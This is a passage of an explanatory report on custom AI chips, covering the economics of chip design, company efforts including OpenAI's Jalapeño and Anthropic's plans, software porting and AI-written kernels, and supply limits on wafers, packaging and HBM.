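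Google has tried to depend less on Broadcom, its partner since the first TPU. It reportedly gave MediaTek of Taiwan a large part of the work on the TPU 8i and has held talks with Marvell about further chips. Having several partners gives Google more power to negotiate prices, and a delay at one doesn't have to hold up every chip. But each partner has its own link circuits, and a chip's layout depends on them, so Google has to choose a partner before the physical design work begins and can't hand a half-finished design to another.

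Amazon does more of the work itself but outsources some of it. Fortune (2025) lists TSMC, Marvell and Intel among the companies Amazon has used to make chips for its data centres.

### How many chips pay for a design?

The usual figure of $500 million goes back at least to a February 2025 Reuters story, published in The Edge Malaysia as *OpenAI set to finalise first custom chip design this year*. Unnamed industry sources said that one version of an ambitious chip could cost that much, and that the necessary software and surrounding hardware could double the total. The Star's *Exclusive-Anthropic weighs building it own AI chips, sources say* (2026) and Jayaprakash, also writing for Reuters, later gave about the same figure for an advanced AI chip, again from unnamed industry sources. These may all be the same estimate repeated. Another Reuters story says only that a single generation costs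 hundreds of millions of dollars.

The company's own engineers account for a small part of the cost. OpenAI's chip team had 40 people in February 2025. A recent Anthropic job listing for chip engineers, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude*, offers $320,000 to $485,000 a year. Forty people at the top of that range would cost about $19 million a year, not counting shares. Most of a $500 million budget must therefore go to other things, such as the partner's engineers, design software licences, and tape-outs.

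A custom chip pays for itself when the total saving equals the design cost. The saving per chip is the difference in lifetime cost between the custom chip and the merchant hardware that would do the same work. With an invented saving of $5,000:

```
chips needed = design cost ÷ saving per chip
             = $500 million ÷ $5,000
             = 100,000
```

The answer depends heavily on a saving that outsiders can't observe. All the savings in this table are illustrative.

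| Saving per chip | Chips needed at $500 million | Chips needed at $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 |
| $5,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| $10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |

The same calculation helps explain why a late error is expensive. Suppose a second manufacturing run costs $30 million. If nothing else changes, the company has to deploy 106,000 chips to break even instead of 100,000. But the chip also arrives six months later, when it may have to compete with a newer GPU. If this reduces the saving to $3,000 per chip, the company needs 177,000 chips, and most of that increase comes from the delay. A company that expects half its designs to fail must also recover two design costs from each success, which doubles the number.

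OpenAI can spread its design costs over many chips. Its agreement with Broadcom covers 10 gigawatts of accelerators and network systems. If each chip needed 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that would be about seven million chips. The 1.4 kilowatts is an assumption for illustration, set at twice Jalapeño's rated power. Designing four generations at $1 billion each would then add only about $560 to the cost of each chip.

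A company that needs 10,000 chips would have to save $50,000 on each to recover $500 million. It is better off buying or renting.

Even a very large order doesn't help if the saving is close to zero. Shan and colleagues estimate that Jalapeño and Nvidia's Vera Rubin produce almost the same number of tokens per dollar, although the Nvidia result benefits from a software technique that OpenAI had not yet used. OpenAI avoids Nvidia's profit margin but pays Broadcom's, which is lower though still high. Electricity may be a stronger reason to make the chip, since OpenAI is short of power and Jalapeño produces more tokens per megawatt.

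A chip can also save money on hardware the company still buys. According to TechNode, OpenAI saw its project partly as a way to strengthen its bargaining position with suppliers. If a credible alternative got a company 5% off a $10 billion order of GPUs, the discount alone would cover a $500 million design.

### Google and Amazon

Google's main advantage is that it has designed TPUs without a break. Its second TPU was well under way before it announced the first, and the third followed the second by only a year. Since each chip takes two to three years to develop, work on successive chips must have overlapped. Engineers could apply what they learned on one chip to the next, and Google could avoid recruiting and training a new team each time.

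Google also kept the basic layout of TPU v2 and mostly enlarged the parts. The vector unit, for example, went from two restricted calculating circuits per lane to four general ones. Jouppi and colleagues say that keeping the layout makes it easier to adapt software to each new chip. Unlike CPU makers, Google doesn't need old compiled programs to run unchanged on new chips, so its engineers can widen the instructions whenever they add hardware.

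Amazon acquired its chip design team in 2015 by buying Annapurna Labs, an Israeli startup, for a reported $350 million. Annapurna's engineers spent several years making networking hardware and server processors for Amazon's cloud before Amazon announced their first AI chip, Inferentia, in 2018. These earlier products were less risky than AI chips and gave the team steady work, whatever happened to the market for AI.

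### Microsoft, Meta and Tesla

Microsoft and Meta both had trouble designing their own chips, despite having plenty of money and enormous data centres. Microsoft's Maia 100 was poorly suited to generative AI, and its successor, the Maia 200, was reportedly delayed by at least six months after late design changes and staff departures.

Meta abandoned a large-scale rollout of an early serving chip in 2022 after a disappointing small trial, and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs instead. It did better after focusing on recommendation systems, a huge workload that it understood well.

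Shan and colleagues cite the two companies as evidence that avoiding Nvidia's margin isn't enough, since their programmes have been running much longer than OpenAI's without "getting off the ground". Both companies have custom chips in use, so that is too harsh as a general description, though it is fairer if it refers to running large language models in volume.

Tesla's Dojo project aimed to build a supercomputer for training driver-assistance systems on video, using a chip called the D1 that Tesla presented in 2021. In August 2025 Elon Musk disbanded the team, arguing that Tesla shouldn't divide its resources between Dojo's chip and the very different one it puts in its cars. Tesla sells well over a million cars a year, and each needs its own computer, so the car chip could repay its design cost much more easily than a chip for a few data centres. About 20 of Dojo's engineers had also reportedly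 left for a startup. In January 2026 Musk said that Tesla would resume work on a third version of Dojo.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI considered building its own foundries but dropped the idea because of the cost and time involved, as Fortune (2024) reported. It concentrated on design instead and hired engineers who had worked on Google's TPU, including the team's leader, Richard Ho. These are the main dates:

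| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Design work and hiring begin |
| October 2024 | About 20 engineers |
| February 2025 | 40 engineers; tape-out expected by the middle of the year |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| About May 2026 | Testing of the first chips begins |
| August 2026 | First performance results; second version being manufactured |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of deployment |
| 2027 | Production increases, with most chips due late in the year |

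OpenAI's nine months from initial design to tape-out are only part of the time it took. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring. The nine months ran from February to November 2025, but in February sources already expected OpenAI to tape out a chip within months. They described that chip as one for training, whereas Jalapeño is for serving. OpenAI may have changed its plans and started counting from the new design. If so, the team had already learned a good deal before the nine months began.

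OpenAI's path from mid-2024 to a first deployment at the end of 2026 takes about two and a half years. That is within Google's normal range, but it is unusual for a first chip from a new team.

In *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), OpenAI reports that Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 or GB300 on three open models. On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño processed 19,641 tokens per second for each kilowatt of rated chip power, and the GB300 processed 11,781. But the GB300 is rated at 1,400 watts and Jalapeño at 700, so each GB300 chip processed about 20% more tokens per second than each Jalapeño. OpenAI considers performance per watt the more useful measure.

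Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied the numbers. The tests used single questions with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and did not cover agentic work. Jalapeño also uses a newer type of high-bandwidth memory than the GB300, so it should be compared with Vera Rubin, which was reaching customers in August. Jalapeño's performance per megawatt was still better than Vera Rubin's in the results published in July. Most Jalapeño production is due in late 2027, so it will mainly compete with the chips Nvidia sells then.

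The second version of OpenAI's chip should deliver about 25% more performance per watt, and two further generations are in development. In August OpenAI was still qualifying the first generation for production, so the chip's good laboratory results don't yet show that it is reliable in large numbers.

### Anthropic's plans

Anthropic is much earlier in the process. In April, The Next Web's *Anthropic is exploring building its own AI chips* (2026) described a project so early that the company might still decide only to buy chips. By August, Anthropic had confirmed that it was forming a chip team, but it gave no timetable. In a job listing, it sought people who had "shipped silicon".

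Anthropic has since tried to bring in chip-design experience quickly. *Exclusive-Anthropic planned, then abandoned $7 billion purchase of MatX, sources say* (Cherney and Hu, 2026) reports that Anthropic discussed buying MatX, a startup founded by former TPU engineers. The talks later turned to a partnership. Anthropic also hired Clive Chan, who had worked on OpenAI's chip, and Amir Salek, who had built Google's first chip team in 2013.

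The $7 billion price for MatX is 14 times the usual estimate for designing a chip, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because Anthropic would have gotten MatX's designs as well as its staff. Still, a company as rich as Anthropic appears to have more trouble finding an experienced team than paying for a design. Companies also keep drawing on the same few people. Former Google engineers have led or founded chip efforts at OpenAI, Groq and MatX, and one has now joined Anthropic.

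In October, Design & Reuse's *Samsung Foundry to Manufacture Anthropic AI ASIC on 2 nm Node* relayed an unconfirmed report that Broadcom was designing a chip for Anthropic and that Samsung would manufacture about 200,000 of them. Each chip would have to save $2,500 to recover $500 million, or $5,000 to recover $1 billion. At the reported 1,300 watts each, the chips would together draw 260 megawatts, about 7% of the 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity that Anthropic has arranged to use from 2027. That order would let Anthropic test its design while relying on other companies' chips for most of its work.

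### Does AI speed up chip design?

OpenAI credits its own models with helping Jalapeño reach tape-out in nine months. OpenAI used the models to explore possible circuits, shorten the cycle of designing and checking, and improve the arithmetic units. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told CNBC that the effect on the timetable "was very surprising to us", according to All About Circuits.

He gave Business Insider a more modest account. According to *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026), Brockman said that engineers first optimised the components themselves, then gave them to the models, which searched for better combinations of settings. This made the components smaller and saved weeks of work. Shan and colleagues report that the vector units shrank by 8% and the matrix units by 10%. If those units together filled half the chip, a share assumed here only for illustration, the saving would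 be 4–5% of the total area. Designers can use that space for more computing units, but the engineers had still produced the original circuits.

Google DeepMind reported a similar result in May 2025. Its AlphaEvolve system, which uses language models to write and improve programs, removed unnecessary bits from a TPU arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised. Google adopted the change for a later TPU.

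HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years as the usual time to reach tape-out. Saving weeks can't explain most of the difference between that and nine months. OpenAI also had experienced engineers, a large budget and no older products to support. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* credits much of the speed to Broadcom's work on the silicon, the network and the packaging. Google's first TPU went from design to production in 15 months, long before such models existed. If manufacturing took six of those months, the design took about nine, although that chip was far simpler.

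Chip design shows little sign of becoming faster or more reliable across the industry. In the 2026 verification survey, most projects were behind schedule and the first-silicon success rate was the lowest recorded. Many of those projects began before the best current models were available, so the survey reflects the tools of 2024 and 2025 more than those of late 2026. Anthropic is now testing how much its Claude models can help with its own chips, according to The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude's Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors*. The company was promoting those skills while selling shares, so a finished chip will be better evidence than its claims.

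Faster design would also leave the time for manufacturing and testing unchanged. Jalapeño's first deployment is planned for about 30 months after the project began, and about 16 of those months came before tape-out. If AI had halved those 16 months, the first chips would still have taken about 22 months to reach a data centre.

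## How hard is it to move software from one chip to another?

An existing model can now run on a different chip after as little as a one-line change, but making it fast can still take months. Developers wrote most AI software for Nvidia's GPUs, so the owner of a custom accelerator has to replace or adapt much of it.

### From model to machine

Three layers of software connect a model to a chip. Developers describe the model in a framework, a library of ready-made operations such as matrix multiplication. The two main frameworks are PyTorch, which Meta began in 2016, and Google's JAX. A compiler then produces the instructions for a particular chip, combining steps where it can. If the compiler's version of an operation is too slow, engineers write a kernel, a small hand-tuned program for that operation.

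| Chip | Usual compilers | Languages for kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU | Inductor (part of PyTorch), XLA | CUDA, Triton |
| AMD GPU | Inductor, XLA | HIP, Triton |
| Google TPU | XLA | Pallas |
| Amazon Trainium | Neuron | NKI |

*Ragged Paged Attention* (2026), which describes one of Google's kernels, calls the route that Pallas programs take an "escape hatch" from XLA. That route gives the programmer direct control over what goes into each memory and when.

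For some operations, the compiler is good enough. *JAXBench* (Tschand, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's hand-tuned kernels with XLA's output on a Trillium TPU. The hand-tuned matrix multiplication kernel was slightly slower than XLA's, but a hand-tuned attention kernel cut the time from 25.2 milliseconds to 6.5. Most of the difficulty in moving a model therefore comes from a fairly small number of kernels.

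### Rewriting attention

During attention, the chip compares each token's query, a list of numbers, with the keys of the other tokens. With 4,096 tokens, this produces up to 16.8 million scores, which take up 34 MB at two bytes each. A first-generation Trainium core has 24 MB of on-chip working memory, so the scores don't fit.

On a GPU, a programmer can write a simple version of attention without specifying where the scores go, because the hardware's caches take care of that. It will be slow, but it will work. On Trainium, the programmer has to plan the copying. A fast version works roughly like this:

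1. Copy the queries of 128 tokens and a block of keys from HBM into the working memory.
2. Swap the rows and columns of one matrix, because the systolic array needs the matrix that stays in its cells in that form.
3. Multiply the two to produce the scores.
4. Convert the scores into shares that add up to one. This requires a total over all the keys, so the program keeps a running total and adjusts it after each block.
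5. Multiply the shares by the values and write only the final result to HBM.

The scores for 128 tokens take up about 1 MB, which fits easily. The best GPU kernels also work in small blocks and manage some memory by hand, so the method carries over. The block sizes, data layout and order of steps usually have to change, and *KForge* (2026) observes that porting a kernel is "rarely a syntactic translation".

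The choice of block size alone can make a large difference. Song and colleagues timed one pair of matrix multiplications on Trainium with different numbers of rows per block:

| Rows per block | 128 | 512 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (milliseconds) | 31.25 | 11.02 | 10.99 | 12.50 |
| Overflow reloaded from HBM (MB) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 931 |

Small blocks made the chip load the same weights repeatedly, while the largest blocks overflowed the working memory. The best size depends on the chip's memory, so an engineer has to find it again for each new chip design.

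Moving software between two makes of GPU is easier but still takes work. AMD has a tool that converts CUDA code into HIP, AMD's own language. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *AMDKernelVault* that the converted code may keep block sizes and memory layouts that suit Nvidia's chips, which can make it run slowly or fail to compile.

### Nvidia's head start

CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. Since its release in 2007, engineers have written a huge number of kernels and debugging tools for it and gained extensive experience with it. PyTorch has strengthened Nvidia's position because its developers designed many features around Nvidia's GPUs, which were already the standard research hardware. By one count, 85% of AI applications use PyTorch (杨, 2026, *谷歌开源 TorchTPU，挑战英伟达 AI 生态主导地位*).

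Even Nvidia's chips need new kernels with each generation. According to *AccelOpt* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), attention kernels took about a year after the H100's 2022 release to reach 37% of the chip's peak speed, and another year to approach 85%. A laboratory that stays with Nvidia therefore still has to do some of the work that switching would require.

The cost of that work matters much less to a large laboratory than to an ordinary customer. Computing cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Saving 1% of that would free $56 million a quarter, enough to employ 112 engineers for a year at an assumed $500,000 each. If a company that spends $1 million a year on rented chips could save 20% by switching, the $200,000 saved each year would pay for one such engineer for less than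 five months.

A laboratory also runs a few models on a great many chips, so each kernel saves far more than it costs to write. An ordinary customer may use a dozen models and depend on other people's libraries for all of them. Deepgram, a speech-recognition company, reported gains on Trainium2, but only after months of tuning, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans TorchNeuron Beta to Bring PyTorch to Trainium Chips* (2026).

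Sometimes the tool needed to move software to a new chip doesn't exist. In *Exploiting Native Hardware Heterogeneity*, He and Cong (2026) wanted to program one of Trainium3's engines directly to speed up a memory lookup in a DeepSeek model. Amazon's official tool for this supports only older chips, so they worked out how Amazon's software loads programs and built their own tool. One step ran up to 4.95 times as fast, but the whole memory module sped up by at most 14%, and only two of the model's 40 layers have such a module.

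### PyTorch without Nvidia

Google first offered PyTorch on TPUs in 2020, through software called PyTorch/XLA. According to *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026), developers had to change their code to mark the parts for compilation, compiling was very slow, and the software lacked PyTorch's normal "eager" mode. Eager mode runs each operation as the program reaches it, so developers can inspect results along the way.

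In October 2026 Google and Meta released a replacement, TorchTPU. A developer changes the device name in the code from "cuda" to "tpu", and the model should run. The team checked this on the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They acknowledge that this change alone won't give the TPU's best speed, because a model's matrix sizes and the way it divides work among chips may suit a GPU better.

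With more tuning, TorchTPU can perform well. Google reports up to 52% utilisation when training the small model Qwen3-8B. 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026) repeats that figure and adds that Google has tested its training software on up to 8,000 Ironwood chips.

Amazon announced similar software, TorchNeuron, in the same week. It runs PyTorch code on Trainium after a basic configuration change, and Amazon is releasing it as an open-source public beta, according to *Amazon challenges Nvidia’s software advantage with new tool* (Bishop, 2026). *AWS, 파이토치 AI 코드 그대로 돌린다⋯'토치뉴런' 공개* (최, 2026) reports that TorchNeuron works on Trainium2 and Trainium3. Amazon is also contributing code to PyTorch to make it less dependent on Nvidia's chips.

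These tools make it much cheaper to try a TPU or Trainium, because a customer can run its own model before paying anyone to tune it.

### How much does tuning gain?

The best-documented tuning study on Trainium combined two changes. Song and colleagues first compressed the model by replacing a large weight matrix with two thinner ones whose product is approximately the same. They then wrote a kernel that kept the intermediate results on the chip. They timed Amazon's own kernel on the original and compressed matrices, then their kernel on the compressed ones. These are averages over inputs of 1,024 to 32,768 tokens:

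| | Original | Compressed | Compressed, with new kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (milliseconds) | 57.89 | 37.47 | 27.63 |
| Operations (trillions) | 2.96 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| Data moved to and from HBM (GB) | 9.93 | 6.52 | 2.47 |
| Utilisation | 64% | 65% | 85% |

Compression accounts for 20.4 of the 30.3 milliseconds saved, and the new kernel for 9.8. Nearly all the increase in utilisation came from the kernel. Compression reduces the work on any chip, so only the kernel's share of the time saved came from using Trainium better.

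Compression also makes the model worse. This test removed 25% of the numbers in the matrices, whereas the 1.21-fold speedup for whole answers comes from 5% compression. Even at 5%, the small model Llama 3.2 1B became noticeably worse at predicting text. Its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, rose from 9.75 to 14.32 on one dataset, and its average accuracy on reasoning tests fell from 43% to 41%. Song and colleagues call the loss negligible, which is hard to accept given the rise in perplexity.

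Zhang and colleagues changed only the kernels. They took 14 kernels from real language-model workloads, most of them generated by Amazon's compiler, and had AI models repeatedly propose, write and time improvements. The kernels' average speed rose from 49% to 61% of the theoretical peak on the first Trainium, and from 45% to 59% on Trainium2. One original program rearranged the same block of data 16 times in a loop, and the AI moved that step outside the loop.

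Attention can gain more from a specialised kernel. Ma and colleagues found that each step of generating an image or video ran 1.2 to 4.3 times as fast with Amazon's attention kernel as with PyTorch/XLA's version. At about 32,800 tokens, the PyTorch/XLA version did not compile.

### Can AI write the kernels?

Language models have been trained on much more CUDA than Pallas or NKI code, and their first attempts at writing Pallas or NKI are poor. In *NKI-Agent*, Tang, Huan and colleagues (2026) gave 150 kernel-writing tasks for Trainium to Claude Opus 4.8, which solved 6% of them on the first attempt. When it could compile its code, test it on a real chip and try again up to ten times, it solved 77.3%. The study tested only whether the kernels were correct, so some may be slow.

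Documentation also helps a great deal. Tschand and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write TPU kernels with feedback from the compiler. Only 5.8% of its attempts were correct, mostly because it invented Pallas functions or misused real ones. Giving it a summary of the TPU's documentation raised this to 37.3%. On eight operations for which Google had hand-tuned kernels, the best AI method averaged 1.60 times XLA's speed, while Google's kernels averaged 2.08 times.

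Two months later, Wang, Cai and colleagues at Google (2026) reported better results in *MaxKernel* with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran five attempts in parallel on each of the same 50 tasks and kept the fastest correct kernel. They got a correct kernel for every task, although they allowed errors of up to 10% in a few. The table shows speeds relative to XLA for some of the eight operations with hand-tuned kernels.

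| Operation | Hand-tuned | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Paged attention | 2.41 | 6.74 |
| Sparse attention | 2.45 | 5.03 |
| Flash attention | 2.47 | 2.37 |
| Plain matrix multiplication | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Ragged paged attention | 4.65 | 1.42 |
| Geometric mean of all eight | 2.43 | 2.69 |

The paper's introduction gives the averages as 2.02 and 2.32, but the eight individual results support the higher pair. Without the paged attention result, the AI would lose its lead, averaging 2.36 to the engineers' 2.43. The AI did worst on ragged paged attention, which handles requests of different lengths together and is especially useful for serving many customers. All these tests used a single chip, so they don't cover the harder problem of coordinating thousands of chips.

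AI-written kernels are also used outside benchmarks. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta's agents worked on dozens of kernels that its recommendation systems run on AMD GPUs, and successfully optimised more than 80% of them. The optimised kernels ran nearly as fast as an expert's and took about a tenth of the time to develop. Meta's engineers expect the method to work on TPUs and Trainium with modest changes.

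The gains can be largest on an obscure chip. Chun (2026), in *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop*, used AI agents to optimize kernels for a sparsely documented accelerator from the South Korean company FuriosaAI. In 12 days, the agents made three kernels 9.3 times as fast as the official versions, on average. The new kernels took at most 25% longer than the minimum time needed to read the model's weights, so the official ones must have taken roughly ten times that minimum.

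AI also improves kernels for Nvidia's chips. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports an AI-generated kernel 1.71 times as fast as the one in FlashInfer, a library of expert-written GPU kernels. But Nvidia's rivals have more to gain because they start with fewer good kernels.

*KernelGenBench* (2026) tested how much harder it is for AI agents to write kernels for chips other than Nvidia's. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote kernels for 110 operations on Nvidia and five other platforms, including those of the Chinese chipmakers Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX. Between 83% and 96% of the kernels were correct, depending on the platform. Writing them took 1.67 to 2 times as long for the other platforms as for Nvidia's, but at worst that meant 18 hours instead of nine, a trivial delay for anyone buying a data centre full of chips. Slow kernels were a bigger problem. On one platform they ran at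 0.18 times the speed of the benchmark's reference versions, compared with 0.86 times on Nvidia.

This matters for export controls because a Chinese developer cut off from Nvidia's chips also loses much of the benefit of CUDA software. AI-written kernels reduce the software loss, but they can't make up for a shortage of chips. Moving software between chips is already getting easier, and the models in these studies are older than the best ones available in December 2026.

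### Anthropic's four kinds of chip

Anthropic runs its models on Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs. Its prospectus describes a "proprietary orchestration layer" that chooses which work to run on which chips across several cloud providers. Forlini reports that Anthropic uses this layer to keep costs down and to depend less on any one supplier. The company says the system took "years of significant investment to build".

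Moving software is hard partly because each kind of chip may need its own version of the code. If a hypothetical model needed 30 custom kernels, supporting four kinds of chip would require up to 120 versions, and more if different generations needed their own. A change to the model's design could mean revising many of them. Anthropic wrote the prospectus to sell shares and had reason to present its software as hard to copy, but its claim of years of work is plausible given how long tuning takes on even one chip.

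The investment lets Anthropic move work between four kinds of chip, an option most customers lack. If one kind becomes scarce or expensive, or a government restricts it, Anthropic can use the other three, provided it can get enough of them.

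## Why can a finished design not simply be manufactured in quantity?

An accelerator consists of one or more processor dies, several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a package that joins them. The designer buys all three from other companies, and the scarcest one limits output:

```
finished chips = the smallest of   chips that the processor dies allow
                                   chips that the packaging allows
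                                   chips that the memory allows
```

A company with enough dies for a million chips, packaging capacity for 800,000 and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for 600,000 can make only 600,000 chips. It then needs electricity to run them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, finds that dies, packaging and HBM have all been in tight supply since 2023.

In 2025, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging were in shorter supply for AI chips than processor wafers, the silicon discs on which a foundry makes many dies at once. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's HBM and of TSMC's advanced packaging, known as CoWoS, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor wafers. An AI company that wanted more wafers could outbid makers of phones and PCs, as Epoch AI points out, but its only serious rivals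 for HBM and packaging were other AI companies.

Epoch AI estimates these shares by inferring the number of chips from revenue and assumed prices. It leaves out any unfinished chips and spare parts that Google and Amazon hold, so those two companies' true shares are probably a little higher.

### Wafers

TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced processors. Epoch AI estimates that 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers on 3nm to 5nm processes were available for chips shipped in 2025. These names once referred to the size of a transistor part, but now they only mark generations. The four AI designers' 12% therefore came to about 400,000 wafers.

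By late 2026 wafers were scarce too. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reports that TSMC was short of both 3nm and 2nm capacity in September, and that Nvidia and Apple were taking the most. One reason is that accelerators have moved to newer processes. Amazon's Trainium2 and Google's sixth-generation TPU use 5nm, while their successors, Trainium3 and Ironwood, use 3nm. AI chip buyers also have less capacity left to gain by outbidding phone makers. In the second quarter of 2026, phones brought in 22% of TSMC's revenue, compared with 66% from high-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips and server processors.

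In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that it takes more than five years to develop a new process, prepare the factories and reach high-volume production. Adding a factory for an existing process is faster. 张, in *台积电法说会*, an account of TSMC's October call, gives these dates for new 3nm plants:

| Plant | Planned start of volume production |
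|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second plant | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional plant | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second plant | 2028 |

Even TSMC, the world's most experienced foundry, needs roughly 15 to 20 months to bring a newly announced plant into production. It announced an additional plant in Tainan in October 2026 and is converting 5nm equipment to make 3nm chips in the meantime. It also expects its 2nm capacity to more than double in 2027.

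That may not be enough. According to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, TSMC expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026. 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, gives a more cautious account of the same call, in which Wei said customers kept raising their forecasts and he couldn't tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow. DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026) still describes advanced capacity as short in late November.

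TSMC's executives had reason to talk up demand, since doubts about AI spending were pushing down chip companies' shares at the time. The company's decision to raise its 2026 investment budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion is more convincing, because it would be left with idle factories if demand fell short.

A chip designer can't easily move its order to another foundry. Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, but each foundry has its own design rules, so engineers would have to redo much of the physical layout and try it out on test chips. If the unconfirmed report mentioned earlier is right and Samsung makes Anthropic's first chip, Anthropic would have to choose Samsung before its engineers finish the design.

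### The machines that print the circuits

A foundry prints circuit patterns onto a wafer with light. The most advanced processes need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. A shorter wavelength can print finer lines in a single exposure. ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, sold 44 of them in 2024. Every new factory for leading-edge chips depends on that small annual supply, and makers of advanced memory use the machines too.

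ASML is expanding, but slowly. On TSMC's July call, a Morgan Stanley analyst said ASML had just announced plans to increase its EUV capacity for 2028. TSMC said then that it foresaw no bottleneck in its own expansion because it orders equipment well in advance, but by October it described the supply of equipment as tight.

Newer machines won't solve this soon. ASML also sells a more precise EUV machine, called High-NA, but 张 reports that TSMC will not use it until 2030, when Wei expects it to be mature and cheap enough for mass production.

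### Advanced packaging

An HBM stack exchanges data with the processor over more than a thousand wires, far more than an ordinary circuit board has room for. In CoWoS packaging, TSMC places the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin base with very fine wiring, then mounts this assembly on a larger board.

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so these figures are outside estimates. The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from Epoch AI. The range for 2026 comes from the research firm TrendForce, as cited by techsoda, in *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*. Chen (2026) calls the 2027 figure market chatter in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. The last figure comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026).

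| Date | CoWoS capacity (wafers per month) |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| End of 2026 | 120,000–140,000 |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 |
| 2028 | 260,000 |

Packaging capacity has grown about ninefold in three years, yet in July Wei said it was so tight that it "limits my customers' growth". TrendForce expected the shortfall to narrow from about 20% of demand early in 2026 to 10% by the end of the year. techsoda concludes from this that the main constraint has moved to HBM. That may be right, but a 10% shortfall would still leave some finished dies waiting for a package, and Chen was still reporting a shortage in September.

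The number of wafers also overstates how many more chips TSMC can package, because packages are growing. Engineers measure them in reticles, a reticle being the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 858 square millimetres. TSMC already makes packages five reticles in size and is developing versions of nine and 14. A standard wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, which sets an upper limit on the number of packages:

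| Package size | Most packages per wafer |
|---|---|
| 5 reticles | 16 |
| 9 reticles | 9 |
| 14 reticles | 5 |

The real numbers are lower because rectangles don't fill a round wafer. If TSMC doubled its wafer capacity while its customers moved from five-reticle packages to nine-reticle ones, it could make only about an eighth more packages, although each would contain nearly twice as much silicon. TSMC is therefore developing a method that uses panels instead of wafers.

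Packaging lines are quicker to add than wafer factories. Chen reported in July that packaging machines took at least seven to nine months to arrive, and that TSMC had not yet chosen which equipment makers to order from. Some customers are turning to other packaging companies, including Amkor and UMC, according to AsiaAI.FYI. Intel offers a rival technology called EMIB-T. Wei welcomed the competition, because most of TSMC's income comes from wafers and a customer who finds packaging elsewhere can buy more of them. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) describes orders also spreading to other foundries and testing companies.

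AsiaAI.FYI also recommends tracking how many of TSMC's Arizona wafers still have to go to Taiwan for packaging. Until TSMC's planned packaging plants in Arizona are running, an accelerator with an American-made processor may still depend on a factory in Taiwan.

### High-bandwidth memory

SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all HBM. SK Hynix had more than half the market in 2025. Each HBM stack consists of eight or more memory dies with thousands of vertical connections running through them. One bad die or connection can ruin the whole stack.

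Micron says HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as the same amount of ordinary memory. To make more HBM, a manufacturer must therefore build new factories or make much less memory for phones and PCs. Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency forecast that the HBM shortage will last until at least the end of 2027.

The shortage has made memory the most expensive part of an accelerator. Epoch AI estimates its share of spending on components for the chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon:

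| | Early 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 52% | 63% |
| Advanced packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Processor dies | 13–14% | 13–14% |
| Other components | 15% | 9% |

A company that designs its own chip avoids Nvidia's profit margin but still pays the memory makers' margin, which has become very large. Wei joked on the July call that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, when TSMC's was 68%. Based on HBM's share of component costs at the end of 2025, a 20% rise in its price would add almost 13% to the component cost of an average accelerator.

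### How much memory does a large order need?

An Ironwood TPU has eight HBM stacks of 24 GiB each. The number of stacks grows quickly with the size of the order:

```
one pod:             9,216 chips × 8 =    73,728 stacks
one million chips:   1,000,000   × 8 = 8,000,000 stacks
```

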